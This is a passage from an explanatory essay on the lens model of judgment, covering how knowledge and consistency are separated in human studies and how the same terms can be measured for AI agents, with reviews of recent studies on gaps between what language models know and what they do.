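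The correction to G is harder to justify. Random variation in a judge's answers lowers R_s, but with enough cases it does not lower G, because the regression averages the variation out. With few cases G falls, by an amount that depends on the number of cases and cues as well as on reliability. In one group, students judging educational questions, the corrected R_s was above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. The uncorrected averages are a better guide to how consistent people are, though even they may be too high, since Kaufmann's earlier adjustment for overfitting lowered R_s.

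### What changes one and not the other

If knowledge and consistency are different, some influences should affect only one of them. The number of cues seems to affect only knowledge. In Karelaia and Hogarth's working paper, G, the measure of knowledge, averaged 0.88 in environments with two or three cues and 0.71 in environments with more, while R_s, the measure of consistency, stayed at about 0.80. However, in their overview of the lens model, Kaufmann and colleagues cite research in which inconsistency varied with both the number of cues and the uncertainty of the task. Overfitting could explain some of the disagreement, because it gets worse as cues are added and can hide a real loss of consistency while exaggerating a loss of knowledge.

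A second contrast, among environments with more than three cues, is harder to explain by overfitting. In some of these environments the researchers gave people the cue values, and in others people had to work the values out themselves, as a doctor does with a biopsy slide. People who worked out the values had better matching (0.80 against 0.67) but were less consistent (0.75 against 0.83). The lower consistency makes sense because errors in reading a cue add scatter to the judgments, but the higher matching is more surprising. The comparison can't establish the cause, because the two sets of environments differed in other ways and only 27 environments required people to find the values.

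Experience may improve consistency without improving knowledge. In Karelaia and Hogarth's unadjusted data, experts had lower matching than novices (0.68 against 0.83) and about the same consistency (0.83 against 0.79). But the experts worked on less predictable tasks with a higher C. After Karelaia and Hogarth adjusted for both differences, experts were more consistent than novices but matched the task no better. The gain in consistency was too small to have a detectable effect on achievement.

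Experts may still know more than novices, because G covers only the knowledge that a weighted sum of the recorded cues can express. Experts' C averaged 0.17, compared with 0.03 for novices, so some of their expertise may lie in cues that the researchers didn't record. An analysis that holds C constant leaves that expertise out of the comparison. In the revised version, Karelaia and Hogarth found no sign that experts relied more on nonlinear strategies, but that doesn't rule out unrecorded cues.

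Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann found a similar pattern. Experts were more consistent than students (an uncorrected R_s of 0.83 against 0.71) but scored lower on knowledge (a G of 0.57 against 0.69). Experts were also more consistent within education (0.92 against 0.66) and psychology (0.85 against 0.74). For business, they report 0.62 for experts and 0.77 for students, but these can't average to the 0.81 they give for business as a whole, so the 0.62 is probably a misprint. The gap in knowledge is weaker evidence about expertise, because the groups usually faced different problems. In psychology, experts had a G of 0.17 and students 0.65, but the experts were detecting lies and predicting violence while most of the students were predicting test scores. Only one of the 31 studies set experts and students the same tasks.

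Practice improves both knowledge and consistency, but in the revised meta-analysis, consistency responded less to learning than any other part of the equation did. Outcome feedback alone reduced consistency and had no effect on matching or overall accuracy. This fits what Hammond and Summers had proposed 35 years earlier. A real fall in consistency should reduce accuracy a little, though, so the fall was presumably small.

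The meta-analysis gives less support to another part of their case, because it found that telling people about their own use of the cues didn't help them learn. Telling them how the cues relate to the criterion did help, which suggests that this was the useful information in Todd and Hammond's comparison. In the working paper, G × R_s rose over an average of 103 trials by 0.35 for people with task information, 0.28 for people with no feedback, and 0.17 for people who saw outcomes. These groups began at different levels, and only ten environments had no feedback, but task information still made a difference after Karelaia and Hogarth adjusted for where people started. Because they analysed the product, we can't tell how much of this gain came from knowledge and how much from consistency.

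### Whether they are separate abilities

Across the environments in the working paper, G and R_s correlated at 0.42. Karelaia and Hogarth took this to mean that people who match the environment better also apply their policies more consistently. If so, the two measures overlap only a little, since a correlation of 0.42 corresponds to 18% of the variance.

But each observation in that analysis is an average over everyone who did a task, so the correlation describes tasks, not people. Some tasks make both knowledge and consistency harder to achieve. When all the cues deserved equal weight, G averaged 0.91 and R_s 0.81. When each cue deserved more weight than all the less important ones combined, they averaged 0.80 and 0.74. Such differences would produce a positive correlation even if, within every task, the most knowledgeable people were no more consistent than the rest. The same problem affects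 their correlation of 0.74 between consistency at the start of training and consistency at the end. They concluded that people who began well kept their advantage, but some tasks may simply have been easier to do consistently from start to finish.

Results for individuals are scarce. In the Brunswik Society's newsletter, Kaufmann counted 35 studies of achievement and classed 20 of them as reporting only aggregate results. The lie detection study discussed earlier did report each of its six judges separately, and the one with the best matching was less consistent than the most accurate one. We'd expect this if matching and consistency were separate abilities, but a sample of six people who each judged 30 records is too small to settle the question.

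Poor knowledge could also cause inconsistency. People who are unsure of a rule may try out different weights, even if they have no lack of control. Even people who always know which rule they are using can look inconsistent if they change it during the study. Peterson, Hammond and Summers showed 29 nurses 200 cases with three cues, and halfway through they changed the correct weights from 2/3, 1/3 and 0 to 0, 1/3 and 2/3. According to Holzworth's summary, the nurses' own weights didn't reach the new order until the third block of 20 cases. But even a nurse who applied the first rule perfectly for 100 cases and the second rule perfectly for the other 100 would get an R_s of only 0.77 from one regression over all 200 cases, if the cues were uncorrelated and equally variable. That is slightly below the average in the meta-analysis.

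The experiments are good evidence that people can know a rule and still apply it unevenly, and that teaching them the rule may not fix this. They don't show that a person's consistency is a trait that stays stable across tasks. A direct test would give the same people several tasks, with repeated cases in each, to see whether those who are erratic on one are erratic on the others. Karelaia and Hogarth couldn't compare people this way because so few of the papers they collected gave results for individuals.

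## Measuring the parts in an AI agent

A test is easier to repeat on an AI agent than on a person. People may remember a case they have seen before, but an agent that starts a new session usually has no memory of earlier ones, so an analyst can give it the same case as often as the budget allows. But no published study appears to report every term of the lens model equation for an AI agent. Laubrock came closest, computing the terms for open language models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. However, those models answered single questions and took no actions, and the paper reports values only for environmental predictability (R_e) and matching (G). To get every term for an agent, an analyst has to combine the psychologists' method with techniques from several related studies.

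### Choosing the decision and the cases

The method needs a decision that the agent makes often and whose right answer someone eventually learns. In this made-up example, a lender uses an agent to predict what percentage of a loan each applicant will repay, and it has 400 old files with known outcomes. Every file contains a form, a long bank statement and a letter from the applicant. The analyst records three cues from each file. Spare income and existing debts are on the form, while missed payments appear only in the bank statement. The analyst should take these cues from the documents rather than the agent's summary, because the agent may have misread something.

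The lender's old files don't show what the applicants it refused would have repaid, so the results apply only to people like those it accepted. Cues in real files also tend to rise and fall together. To separate their effects on the agent, the analyst can copy a file and change one cue at a time. The copies show what the agent responds to, but they can't help to estimate R_e or residual agreement (C), because nobody knows how much the altered applicant would have repaid.

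*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) used this technique on 13 language models. In each of its 500 scenarios, two sources disagreed about a fact. The researchers swapped only the sources' track records and measured how much the model's choices changed. They asked which source had the better record in a separate request, so that one answer couldn't influence the other. On the most tightly controlled scenarios, Qwen3.8-27B identified the better record 99.5% of the time, but the swap had no net effect on its choices. GPT-6 Sol always identified the better record, and the swap reversed its choice every time. Neither model's choices were wrong, because the scenarios didn't establish which source was right. But asking the models only about the track records would have missed this difference between them.

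### Repeating the runs

The lender runs each file through the agent five times, in a new session each time, for 2,000 runs in total. The correlation between runs of the same file is the agent's repeatability. The analyst should fit the agent's formula to single runs, because averaging the five predictions first would remove most of the noise that consistency (R_s) is supposed to detect. For the lender's agent, averaging would raise R_s from 0.71 to 0.81.

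Identical repeats reveal only the variation that comes from chance. They can't show whether the agent would decide differently if someone reworded its instructions, as Zhu (2026) points out in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*. To test that, the lender has to run the files again with several paraphrases of the instructions, and Zhu calculates that three are too few for a precise estimate. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a study of how language models choose between gambles, put every question to each model ten times in identical form, and separately scored how much the choices changed with the order of the options, the type of explanation in the prompt and the framing as a gain or a loss.

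### Fitting the two formulas

Suppose that the three cues are uncorrelated. If the analyst measures each cue in standard deviations from its average, and both the repayments and the predictions in standard deviations of the true repayments, the two regressions give

repayment = 0.3 × spare income − 0.2 × debts − 0.6 × missed payments

prediction = 0.3 × spare income − 0.2 × debts − 0.15 × missed payments

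The agent seems to know how much income and debts matter but to give missed payments only a quarter of the right weight. Before trying the obvious fix of telling it that missed payments are important, the analyst checks the logs and finds that the agent opened the bank statement in only one run out of four. In the other runs, it assumed an average payment record.

| Runs | Achievement | G | R_e | R_s | C | Repeatability |
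|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Agent opened the statement | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Agent didn't open it | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.89 |

(These are the values that a very large set of files would give. With 400, the margin of error on achievement would be about 0.08 either way.)

When the agent read the statement, it weighted all three cues correctly. But it applied the right policy a quarter of the time, so its matching over all runs was only 0.80. A regression over all runs averages the weight the agent used when it read the statement with the zero weight it used when it didn't, which made an inconsistent search look like a gap in knowledge. This can happen whenever an agent has to find its cues in documents or through tools, and a regression on the final answers alone can't reveal it.

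The comparison between the two groups of runs is fair only if the agent opened bank statements at random. An agent might open them mainly for applicants who look doubtful, and then the groups would contain different kinds of applicants. A better test is to paste the bank statement into the first message for every file and run all 400 again. If achievement rises to 0.65, the agent had the knowledge but failed to open the statements when it needed them.

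### What a more flexible model picks up

Repeatability is 0.70 over all runs and R_s² is 0.50, so 20% of the variance in predictions comes from policy that the formula missed. The analyst suspects that the agent is responding to something in the letters, scores each one for politeness, and adds politeness to both formulas. R_s rises to 0.84 and G falls to 0.68. Achievement stays at 0.40 because the agent's predictions haven't changed. The agent had been favoring polite applicants, although politeness doesn't predict repayment. Adding politeness to the formulas reclassifies this habit from inconsistency to a wrong weight, so the measured split between knowledge and execution depends partly on which cues the analyst records.

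No formula based on the contents of the files can predict the part of a judgment that changes from run to run, so the agent's true R_s can't exceed the square root of its repeatability, which is 0.84 here. An analyst who isn't sure what to add to the formula can fit a more flexible model, such as a large collection of decision trees, to find curves and interactions. If that model reaches an R_s of 0.95 on the files used to fit it, it has fitted noise.

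The analyst should therefore fit both models on most of the files and test them on the rest. All five runs of a file, and any altered copies, must stay in the same set, or a flexible model can score well by recognizing the file. Laubrock kept related texts together in this way. The study used 34 text properties as cues for whether a person or an AI had written each of 300 chat messages, and R_e was 0.56 on the messages used for fitting and 0.40 on held-out ones.

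The two sides of the equation may not be equal with decision trees or on held-out files. The simplest approach is therefore to use the flexible model to find missing terms, add those terms to both regressions, and check that the results still hold on held-out files.

### Yes-or-no decisions

The lender's agent predicts a percentage, but many agents approve or refuse, and many tests score agents only as pass or fail. The equation still holds if the analyst codes the answers as 0 and 1, but R_s becomes harder to interpret. For example, an agent might score each applicant with a weighted sum of the cues and approve everyone above a threshold, without error. If the scores follow a bell curve, its R_s is 0.80 when it approves half the applicants and 0.47 when it approves one in twenty. The agent is perfectly consistent in both cases, but it looks erratic at the stricter threshold because a weighted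 sum fits the answers poorly when nearly all of them are 0.

One way around this is to recover a graded answer. With an open model, the analyst can read the probabilities of the two answers directly, as Laubrock did. This skips the random sampling a model normally uses to pick its words, so it can't measure variation between runs. Laubrock also averaged each judgment over both orders of the answer options, although the models' yes-or-no answers often depended on the order. Those choices suited a study of what models represent, but an R_s calculated from the same data would overstate how consistent the models' answers are in ordinary use.

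Another way is to replace R_s with a measure that doesn't depend on the approval rate. The usual one is the *AUC*, the chance that a formula ranks a randomly chosen approved case above a randomly chosen refused one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC doesn't fit into the equation, but it allows a fairer comparison between strict and lenient agents.

### When the output is a sequence of actions

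An agent that handles a whole loan might request documents, query a credit agency, write to the applicant and finally make a payment. Achievement can still be measured if someone can score the final result, and so can repeatability. G, R_s and C don't apply to the sequence as a whole, because calculating them requires regressing a single judgment on a fixed set of cues, and the agent's early actions determine which cues it sees later.

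They can still apply to one decision within the sequence, such as whether to ask for more documents. The analyst saves the record of a run just before that decision and has the agent take the next step many times from the same point, so every repeat starts with the same information. But the agent may behave differently in situations it reaches by itself. For example, if all the saved records come from runs that were going well, the test won't show how the agent recovers from its own mistakes.

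*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) measured repeatability over 8,000 runs by counting the distinct sequences of actions that an agent produced on the same task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the most accurate model and the most repeatable, with an average of 2.3 sequences. On the hardest questions, however, repeatable behavior was usually wrong. Of the 61 cases where a model behaved consistently on these questions, 52 were marked incorrect. About 30% of those 52 were right answers in unexpected wording, which leaves roughly 36 real errors. Counting sequences can also exaggerate inconsistency, since an agent can check the policy before the order in one run and after it in the next without making a mistake.

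### Comparing cue weights with an institution's

*Whose Alignment?* has the design closest to the lender's. It fitted regressions to the past decisions of two institutions and to language models' decisions on the same cases, then compared the weights.

In the larger comparison, ten models judged 1,000 European Court of Human Rights cases about the right to a fair trial, with each case described by 45 yes-or-no facts. The study measured how closely each model's weights matched the court's using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two sets of weights are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common. Similarity ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini, and models with weights closer to the court's reached its verdict more often. Describing the court's weights in the prompt raised similarity by 0.91 for GPT-5.4-nano and 0.68 for Claude Haiku 4.5, as you'd expect if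 those models hadn't known the court's policy.

The other comparison used German consumer credit records, which the study treats as a bank's past decisions. On a set with equal numbers of good and bad risks, five models agreed with the bank between 44% and 54% of the time, which is about chance. But their decisions were far from random, since a formula based on the cues predicted each model's decisions on held-out cases with an AUC between 0.91 and 0.94, compared with 0.78 for the bank's own decisions. This is the clearest published example of language models consistently applying a policy that doesn't match the task.

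It is less clear that the models lacked knowledge. When the prompt described the bank's weights, the models relied more on legitimate cues such as the applicant's checking account, but they did not rely more on sex or foreign-worker status, which the bank had also used. They may have declined to copy discrimination, and a regression can't distinguish a model that doesn't know a rule from one that won't follow it. Asking the models about their weights wouldn't have settled this either. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated foreign-worker status as highly important in 57% of cases, although the models' fitted weights for it were, on average, smaller than the bank's.

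Cosine similarity equals G when the cues are standardized and uncorrelated, as in the lender's files, but the two can differ widely when cues are correlated. If two cues correlate at 0.9, and the agent uses only one while the task depends only on the other, the cosine similarity is 0 and G is 0.9. *Whose Alignment?* also reports no repeated runs, and its models received each case as a structured profile, so they didn't have to find the cues themselves.

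### Seeing the cues and weighing them

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined both steps in AI judges, which are language models that decide which of two answers to a question is better. They had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, once overall and once on each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail. They then fitted a formula that predicted each judge's overall choice from its own attribute judgments. They left two judges out of this analysis because their attribute judgments depended heavily on which answer came first.

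When two of the remaining 19 judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, so most of the disagreement seems to have come from how they weighted the attributes rather than how they perceived them. But agreement was lower on correctness, which is probably the attribute that matters most to a lender. Among all 21 judges, pairs that chose different winners agreed only 66% of the time about whether the final answer was correct and 64% of the time about factual accuracy, compared with 91.5% for harmfulness.

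Each judge's weights were very stable, with the full set having an estimated reliability between 0.91 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect. The researchers estimated this by comparing weights fitted to separate halves of the data. This stability doesn't show that the judges were consistent, because random slips average out over thousands of pairs. Better evidence is that the formulas predicted about 82% of the judges' choices, but without repeated runs, nobody can tell how much of the other 18% was noise.

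Cao and colleagues also kept the attribute judgments and replaced the weights with new ones fitted to human preferences and other reference labels. On held-out pairs, average agreement with those labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. Some of that gain may have come from consistency, since a formula applies its weights the same way every time. An analyst could check this by measuring how well each judge's own formula agrees with the labels. Any improvement over the judge comes from consistency, and the rest of the gain comes from better weights.

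In Laubrock's study, some models weighted cues in the wrong direction. Most of the models that had gone through post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, had a G between −0.49 and −0.61 on the chat messages. Several of them treated long words and formal style as signs of AI authorship, but in these messages people used more long words than the AI did. On a second task, spotting fake hotel reviews, post-training lowered one model's G from 0.83 to 0.26 and raised another's from 0.17 to 0.53, so it can evidently worsen the match between a model and a task as well as improve it.

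### Reliability figures that describe the cases

Researchers who evaluate AI judges have begun to use reliability statistics from educational testing, and Zhu shows how easily these can mislead. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-point checklists. The answers were constructed so that the correct marks were known exactly. KR-20, a standard measure of internal consistency, was 0.52 for both the correct marks and the model's marks, though many readers would take that value as a sign of a poor judge. In a simulation that held the judge's error rate at 4.7%, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

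R_s has the same weakness, because it is also a ratio that depends on how much the cases differ. If the lender tested its agent on applicants whose incomes, debts and payment records varied half as much, R_s would fall from 0.71 to 0.52 even if the agent did not change. R_s values are therefore comparable only between agents tested on the same files.

Zhu recommends calculating every statistic for the correct answers as well as for the judge's. The lens model equation already includes this check, because an agent that was always right would have an R_s equal to R_e. The lender's agent has an R_s of 0.71, so it appears as consistent as a perfect forecaster, whose R_s would be 0.70. Only repeatability distinguishes the two, because it is 0.70 for the agent and would be 1 for the forecaster. Error rates can also show leniency that no reliability coefficient would reveal. Zhu's judge gave credit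 for 10.4% of the points that an answer had left out and refused credit for only 0.1% of those it contained.

Agreement between several models can't replace a known right answer. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) examined panels of 5 to 17 AI judges on five sets of questions and found that the majority was wrong on 19% to 37% of items. The paper also developed a risk score based on the panel's uncertainty, how far each judge departs from what the others would predict, and, where the data allow, how much the answers change with the order of the options or the marking instructions. Even in the half of the items that this score rated safest, the majority was wrong about 15% of the time on average. Models with similar training may share the same wrong weights, which would make them reliably agree on wrong answers.

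He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, write that language models often label text more consistently than people do, and suggest that the weights models give to cues are also more stable. They cite earlier work for the first claim and don't test either one. Their experiment replaced one person at a time with GPT-4o mini in a group of raters and checked whether agreement within the group changed. For film ratings it stayed at 0.199, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the truth of political statements it moved from 0.098 to 0.100, but the estimates varied too much to pass the researchers' test of equivalence. Replacing a person with random labels lowered agreement on the statements only to 0.090, so the measure could hardly have detected an erratic rater. To find out whether the model is more consistent than people, the researchers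 would have had to ask both to label the same items again.

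## When an agent states the right answer and acts otherwise

An agent may state the right answer, or hold it somewhere in its internal states, and then do something else. Researchers call this the *knowing-doing gap* or *knowledge-action gap*. To measure it, they need evidence of knowledge that doesn't come from the agent's actions. Some read the reasoning the agent writes before it acts. Others train *probes*, small statistical models that predict a fact from the numbers inside the network. A third approach compares the agent with an ideal policy that sees the same information, so missing information can't explain the agent's losses.

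Each of these can mislead. The written reasoning may not have produced the action, and researchers may misread it. A probe can find information that the agent never uses. An ideal policy may rely on facts about the task that nobody told the agent.

### A correct calculation and the wrong button

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma2, a family of open models from Google, on a gambling problem. The model has 50 presses to collect as much as it can from a set of imaginary buttons, each of which pays a random amount around its own fixed average. A standard solution scores each button by its average payout so far plus a bonus that shrinks the more it is pressed. An untried button has an infinite bonus, so a player following this rule tries every button once before favoring the ones that pay best. The researchers asked the 27-billion-parameter model to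 write out the rule, calculate the scores and act on them.

Over 64 games, the model's calculation ranked the right button highest in 87% of decisions (the paper's appendix has 89%). But when the calculation was right, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases, it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. The introduction gives the last figure as 64%, perhaps because one number is a share of all decisions and the other a share of those with a correct calculation.

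Most of these errors repeat the same mistake of leaving a button untried. Once the model has tried every button, the best one it has tried is also the best overall, and pressing it counts as correct. A press can therefore count as greedy only while some button remains untried. If the model never presses the last button, every remaining turn is scored as an error, so this habit alone could account for most of the gap. In a related test, Schmied and colleagues had the same model try every button once at the start, and it then almost matched the ideal rule.

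Schmied and colleagues also trained the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for the payouts they earned after writing out their reasoning. Both models then lost less money compared with perfect play. The smaller one tried 12 percentage points more of the buttons, and an extra reward for trying new ones raised the share tried from about 50% to 70%. The researchers conclude that training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but they give no before-and-after figure for the gap, which they had measured in the largest model. Their results show that training made the models explore more, and too little exploration was the models' main fault.

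### Misreading the reasoning

Some apparent gaps between reasoning and action come from how researchers read the reasoning. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play Texas Hold'em poker and compared the decision each model reached in its reasoning with the move it made. A simple program that searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" found a mismatch in 26% of the Claude Haiku 4.5 decisions it could interpret and 22% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Wang had also told the models to write their decision on a labeled line before moving. When that line was compared with the move, the mismatch was only 0.7% for Haiku and 1.8% for Flash-Lite. The program had often picked out a move the model had considered and rejected.

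This is the strongest evidence against a large gap. It suggests that agents nearly always carry out a decision they have just announced. But the labeled line came right before the move, so the models had to do little more than copy a word.

Wang did find a gap earlier in the process, between the rule Haiku wrote down and the decision it made. In a separate test, Haiku had to write down its chance of winning, the cost of staying in as a share of the pot, a rule for comparing the two, and then its decision. The rule was to fold if the chance was below the cost, raise if it was more than five percentage points above, and otherwise call. In one hand, Haiku put its chance at 42% and the cost at 17% and wrote out the rule. It should then have raised, but it called because the hand seemed marginal. Errors of this kind made up 218 of the 653 wrong decisions that Wang could analyze, and in all but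 one Haiku acted more cautiously than the rule required. When Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, these errors fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. They made up 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's errors, compared with a third of Haiku's.

These errors may not be failures to use knowledge. The prompt supplied the rule, which is crude and doesn't account for position or later rounds of betting. Haiku may have acted on its own view of poker rather than on the rule it had to write down.

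Wang's result also does little to weaken the finding about Gemma2. Schmied and colleagues had the model mark its button scores in the response, so they didn't have to guess its conclusion from loose phrases. They compared the action with the calculation, not with an announced decision, and Wang also found errors in the step from calculation to decision.

### What probes can find

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, used probes on three open models playing a repeated game against an opponent with fixed habits. In each round both players chose A or B, and the prompt listed the payoffs and all the past moves. Just before each of the model's moves, a probe used its internal states to estimate how often the opponent would choose each action. The best reply to that estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama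 3.1 70B achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over choosing at random.

The prompt told the models to answer with a single letter, so they had no chance to reason first. The knowledge they failed to use was also modest, roughly a count of the opponent's past choices. A simple predictor that used only the moves listed in the prompt was almost as accurate as the probe. The models still failed to use information in the prompt, but that failure doesn't require any hidden understanding of the opponent.

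The gap remained when the researchers replaced random sampling with each model's most likely choice, so unlucky draws don't explain it. A preference for the letter A explains part of it. The model often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the better reply, but gave B a much lower probability when B was better. The preference stayed with the letter A when the researchers swapped the labels.

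*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that reasons before it moves. The researchers had gpt-oss-20b, an open model with 20 billion parameters, navigate a small grid to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Probes estimated the model's belief about its position, and a second statistical model used its moves to infer the value it assigned to each position. The gap was how much lower the chosen move's value was than the best move's, under those estimates. It was 0.467 when the researchers forced a move before any reasoning, and 0.268 after reasoning.

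Meanwhile, the probes' accuracy on the model's exact position fell from 35% to 13%. Reasoning therefore seems to have brought the model's moves closer to its estimated beliefs without making those beliefs more precise. The size of the improvement is uncertain, though, because the inferred values predicted the model's move only 29% of the time before reasoning and 45% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Okcu and colleagues also fitted separate values for the two stages, so the two gaps may not be on the same scale.

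The researchers then tested whether the model's decision depended on the information a probe could read from its internal states. Near the end of the reasoning, the probe predicted fairly well how settled the model was on a move. But when the researchers pushed those states toward a particular move, the model chose it in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than after a random push. Adding one sentence to the reasoning in favor of the model's second choice changed the preferred move far more often: in every case where the eventual choice had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where it was 0.95 or higher. The pushes may have missed the part of the network that matters, but they show why a successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information.

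### An ideal policy that sees only what the agent sees

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) bases its test on a fairer ideal policy. The agent manages the stock of an electronics importer for 26 simulated weeks. It can't directly see problems such as a congested port, a failing supplier or a change in demand, and has to infer them from noisy weekly figures. Each week it places an order and writes down what it thinks is happening. Sea freight normally costs $4 a unit and takes three weeks, while air freight costs $15 and takes one. Each unit of unmet demand costs $20, so diagnosing a problem early can save money.

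The ideal policy gets the same weekly figures. It updates the probability of each problem, simulates about 200 possible futures, and takes the cheapest of a small set of actions. The simple rule tops up the stock to a fixed level regardless of any warning signs. The skill score is 0 for an agent that spends as much as the simple rule and 1 for one that matches the ideal policy. In one scenario, the simple rule cost $9,101, the ideal policy $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, so Claude scored 0.26. The table covers 50 scenarios, with one run per model in each.

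| Model | Problems it noticed | Average delay (weeks) | Skill score | Ran out of stock in weeks when it had named a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 34% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 26% |

All four models noticed most of the problems, usually in the week they began, yet two of them scored worse on average than a rule that notices nothing. (The figures for noticing carry no penalty for false alarms, so they may flatter a model that sees trouble everywhere.)

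Deb and Krishnan advise against ranking models by the last column, even though it appears to measure the gap directly. Problems severe enough for a model to notice were also severe enough to cause shortages, and every model ran out of stock more often in weeks when it had named a real problem than in weeks when it had missed one. An agent can also avoid running out by overspending. DeepSeek responded to a two-week canal closure by locking in freight rates, flying in goods and ordering 80 more units, although 117 were already on the way and demand was about 20 a week. GPT-5.4 tended to do too little. In 87% of the scenarios with a spike in freight prices, it never locked its rate, although it mentioned such spikes in its reasoning.

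The ideal policy has one advantage over the agents, which Deb and Krishnan disclose, in that it knows the true odds. For example, it knows that a congested port has an 85% chance of staying congested the next week, while the agents had only a description in words. An agent that notices the congestion but expects it to clear within days lacks knowledge, and the skill score doesn't separate that from a failure to act. Even an agent that knew the odds might not know how much extra stock to order. STOCKTAKE makes a good case that failing to notice problems isn't these agents' main trouble, but some of what it calls a failure to act may come from not knowing the right response.

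### When reasoning helps

In the grid experiment, the gap shrank after the model had reasoned. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) found a much larger difference between two versions of one model, though only on some tasks. They asked 18 models which tools a task would require, without letting them start on it. In a separate run, each model did the task, with tool use optional. Some of the 1,076 tasks required tools throughout, some for only part of the work, and the rest not at all.

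On tasks that required tools throughout, the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B judged the need for tools correctly but acted wrongly 43.9% of the time, and judged it wrongly but acted correctly 1.3% of the time. Li and colleagues subtract the second figure from the first, which gives a gap of 42.6 percentage points. The gap was 2.0 points for the version trained to reason before answering. The next table shows how often five models judged the need for tools correctly but acted wrongly on each kind of task.

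| Model | Tools required | Tools required for part of the task | No tools required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, ordinary | 44% | 4% | 2% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 4% | 4% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, ordinary | 10% | 1% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 6% | 13% | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 74% | 39% |

On tasks that required no tools, reasoning made mismatches between judgment and action more common in both Qwen and Claude. The ordinary version of Qwen judged only 8% of these tasks correctly, so it had few correct judgments to act against. The reasoning version judged 25% correctly but still used a tool in most of those cases. GPT-5 judged 82% of the mixed tasks correctly but chose the right set of tools in only about a tenth of those. The gap can widen when a model's knowledge improves faster than its actions, even if neither gets worse.

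Many of the wrong actions did little harm. The reasoning version of Claude completed 96% of the tasks that needed no tools, although it avoided using tools in only 11% of them. Li and colleagues count every tool call on these tasks as an error. An unnecessary call adds time and expense, but checking an answer with a tool can be a sensible habit.

### What size changes

*Say One Thing, Do Another?* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of size more directly. It used UI-TARS, a family of agents that operate phones, in versions with 2, 7 and 72 billion parameters. At each step, a separate model read the agent's reasoning and worked out which tap, swipe or other action it implied. The *execution gap* was the share of steps where the reasoning implied the right action but the agent did something else. As the models grew, their reasoning became more accurate and the execution gap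 shrank, though it was still above 10% at 72 billion parameters. Scaling therefore improved both knowledge and execution in this family, which counts against the hypothesis that execution stays flat.

The remaining 10% may overstate the problem. The model that interpreted the reasoning was also given the screen, so it could sometimes have found the right action even when the reasoning was vague. Dong and colleagues checked its interpretations against human ones, but only on examples where both human annotators agreed, which leaves out the hardest cases. They also required the action to match in every detail, so an agent that chose the right icon but misplaced the tap would add to the execution gap.

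In the button game, larger Gemma2 models mostly stopped copying the most frequent button. They also left fewer buttons untried, but still missed many. When the researchers filled the history with repeats of one button, the 2-billion-parameter model chose it 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the 27-billion-parameter model. But with ten buttons, the 27-billion-parameter model tried only 65% of them, the same as the 9-billion-parameter model. In Sobotka and colleagues' games, the gap between stating the right answer and acting on it largely closed for the newer GPT-5.4 mini when there were two actions, but reopened when there were three.

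Larger models also still neglect some of the advice they receive. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that keep notes from earlier tasks. Some notes were full records of successful attempts, and others were short lessons drawn from them. Performance usually fell sharply when the researchers emptied the records or replaced them with irrelevant ones, but it usually changed little when they replaced the lessons with irrelevant advice or meaningless symbols. The pattern held for six Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, even though each model wrote its own lessons and the larger models should have written better ones. Results were similar for newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

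An agent can have good reason to ignore a lesson. Zhao and colleagues found that many of the lessons were too vague to guide a decision, and that on some tasks the models already knew enough to do without them. The experiment shows a knowledge-action gap only where the lesson was both useful and new to the agent, and the overall results don't separate those cases from the rest.

### Steady neglect and random lapses

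An agent can fail to act on what it knows, either in the same way every time or only now and then. Suppose two agents handle the shop's damage claims, and both always write the right formula, 0.4 × price + 6 × damage score, in their reasoning. The first agent then pays according to price alone. The second pays the amount it calculated on 55% of claims, and on the rest it pays the amount for another claim picked at random. The lens model measures below assume the same spread of prices and damage scores as before.

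| Agent | Matching (G) | Consistency (R_s) | Correlation between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ignores damage when it pays | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pays the wrong claim's amount 45% of the time | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

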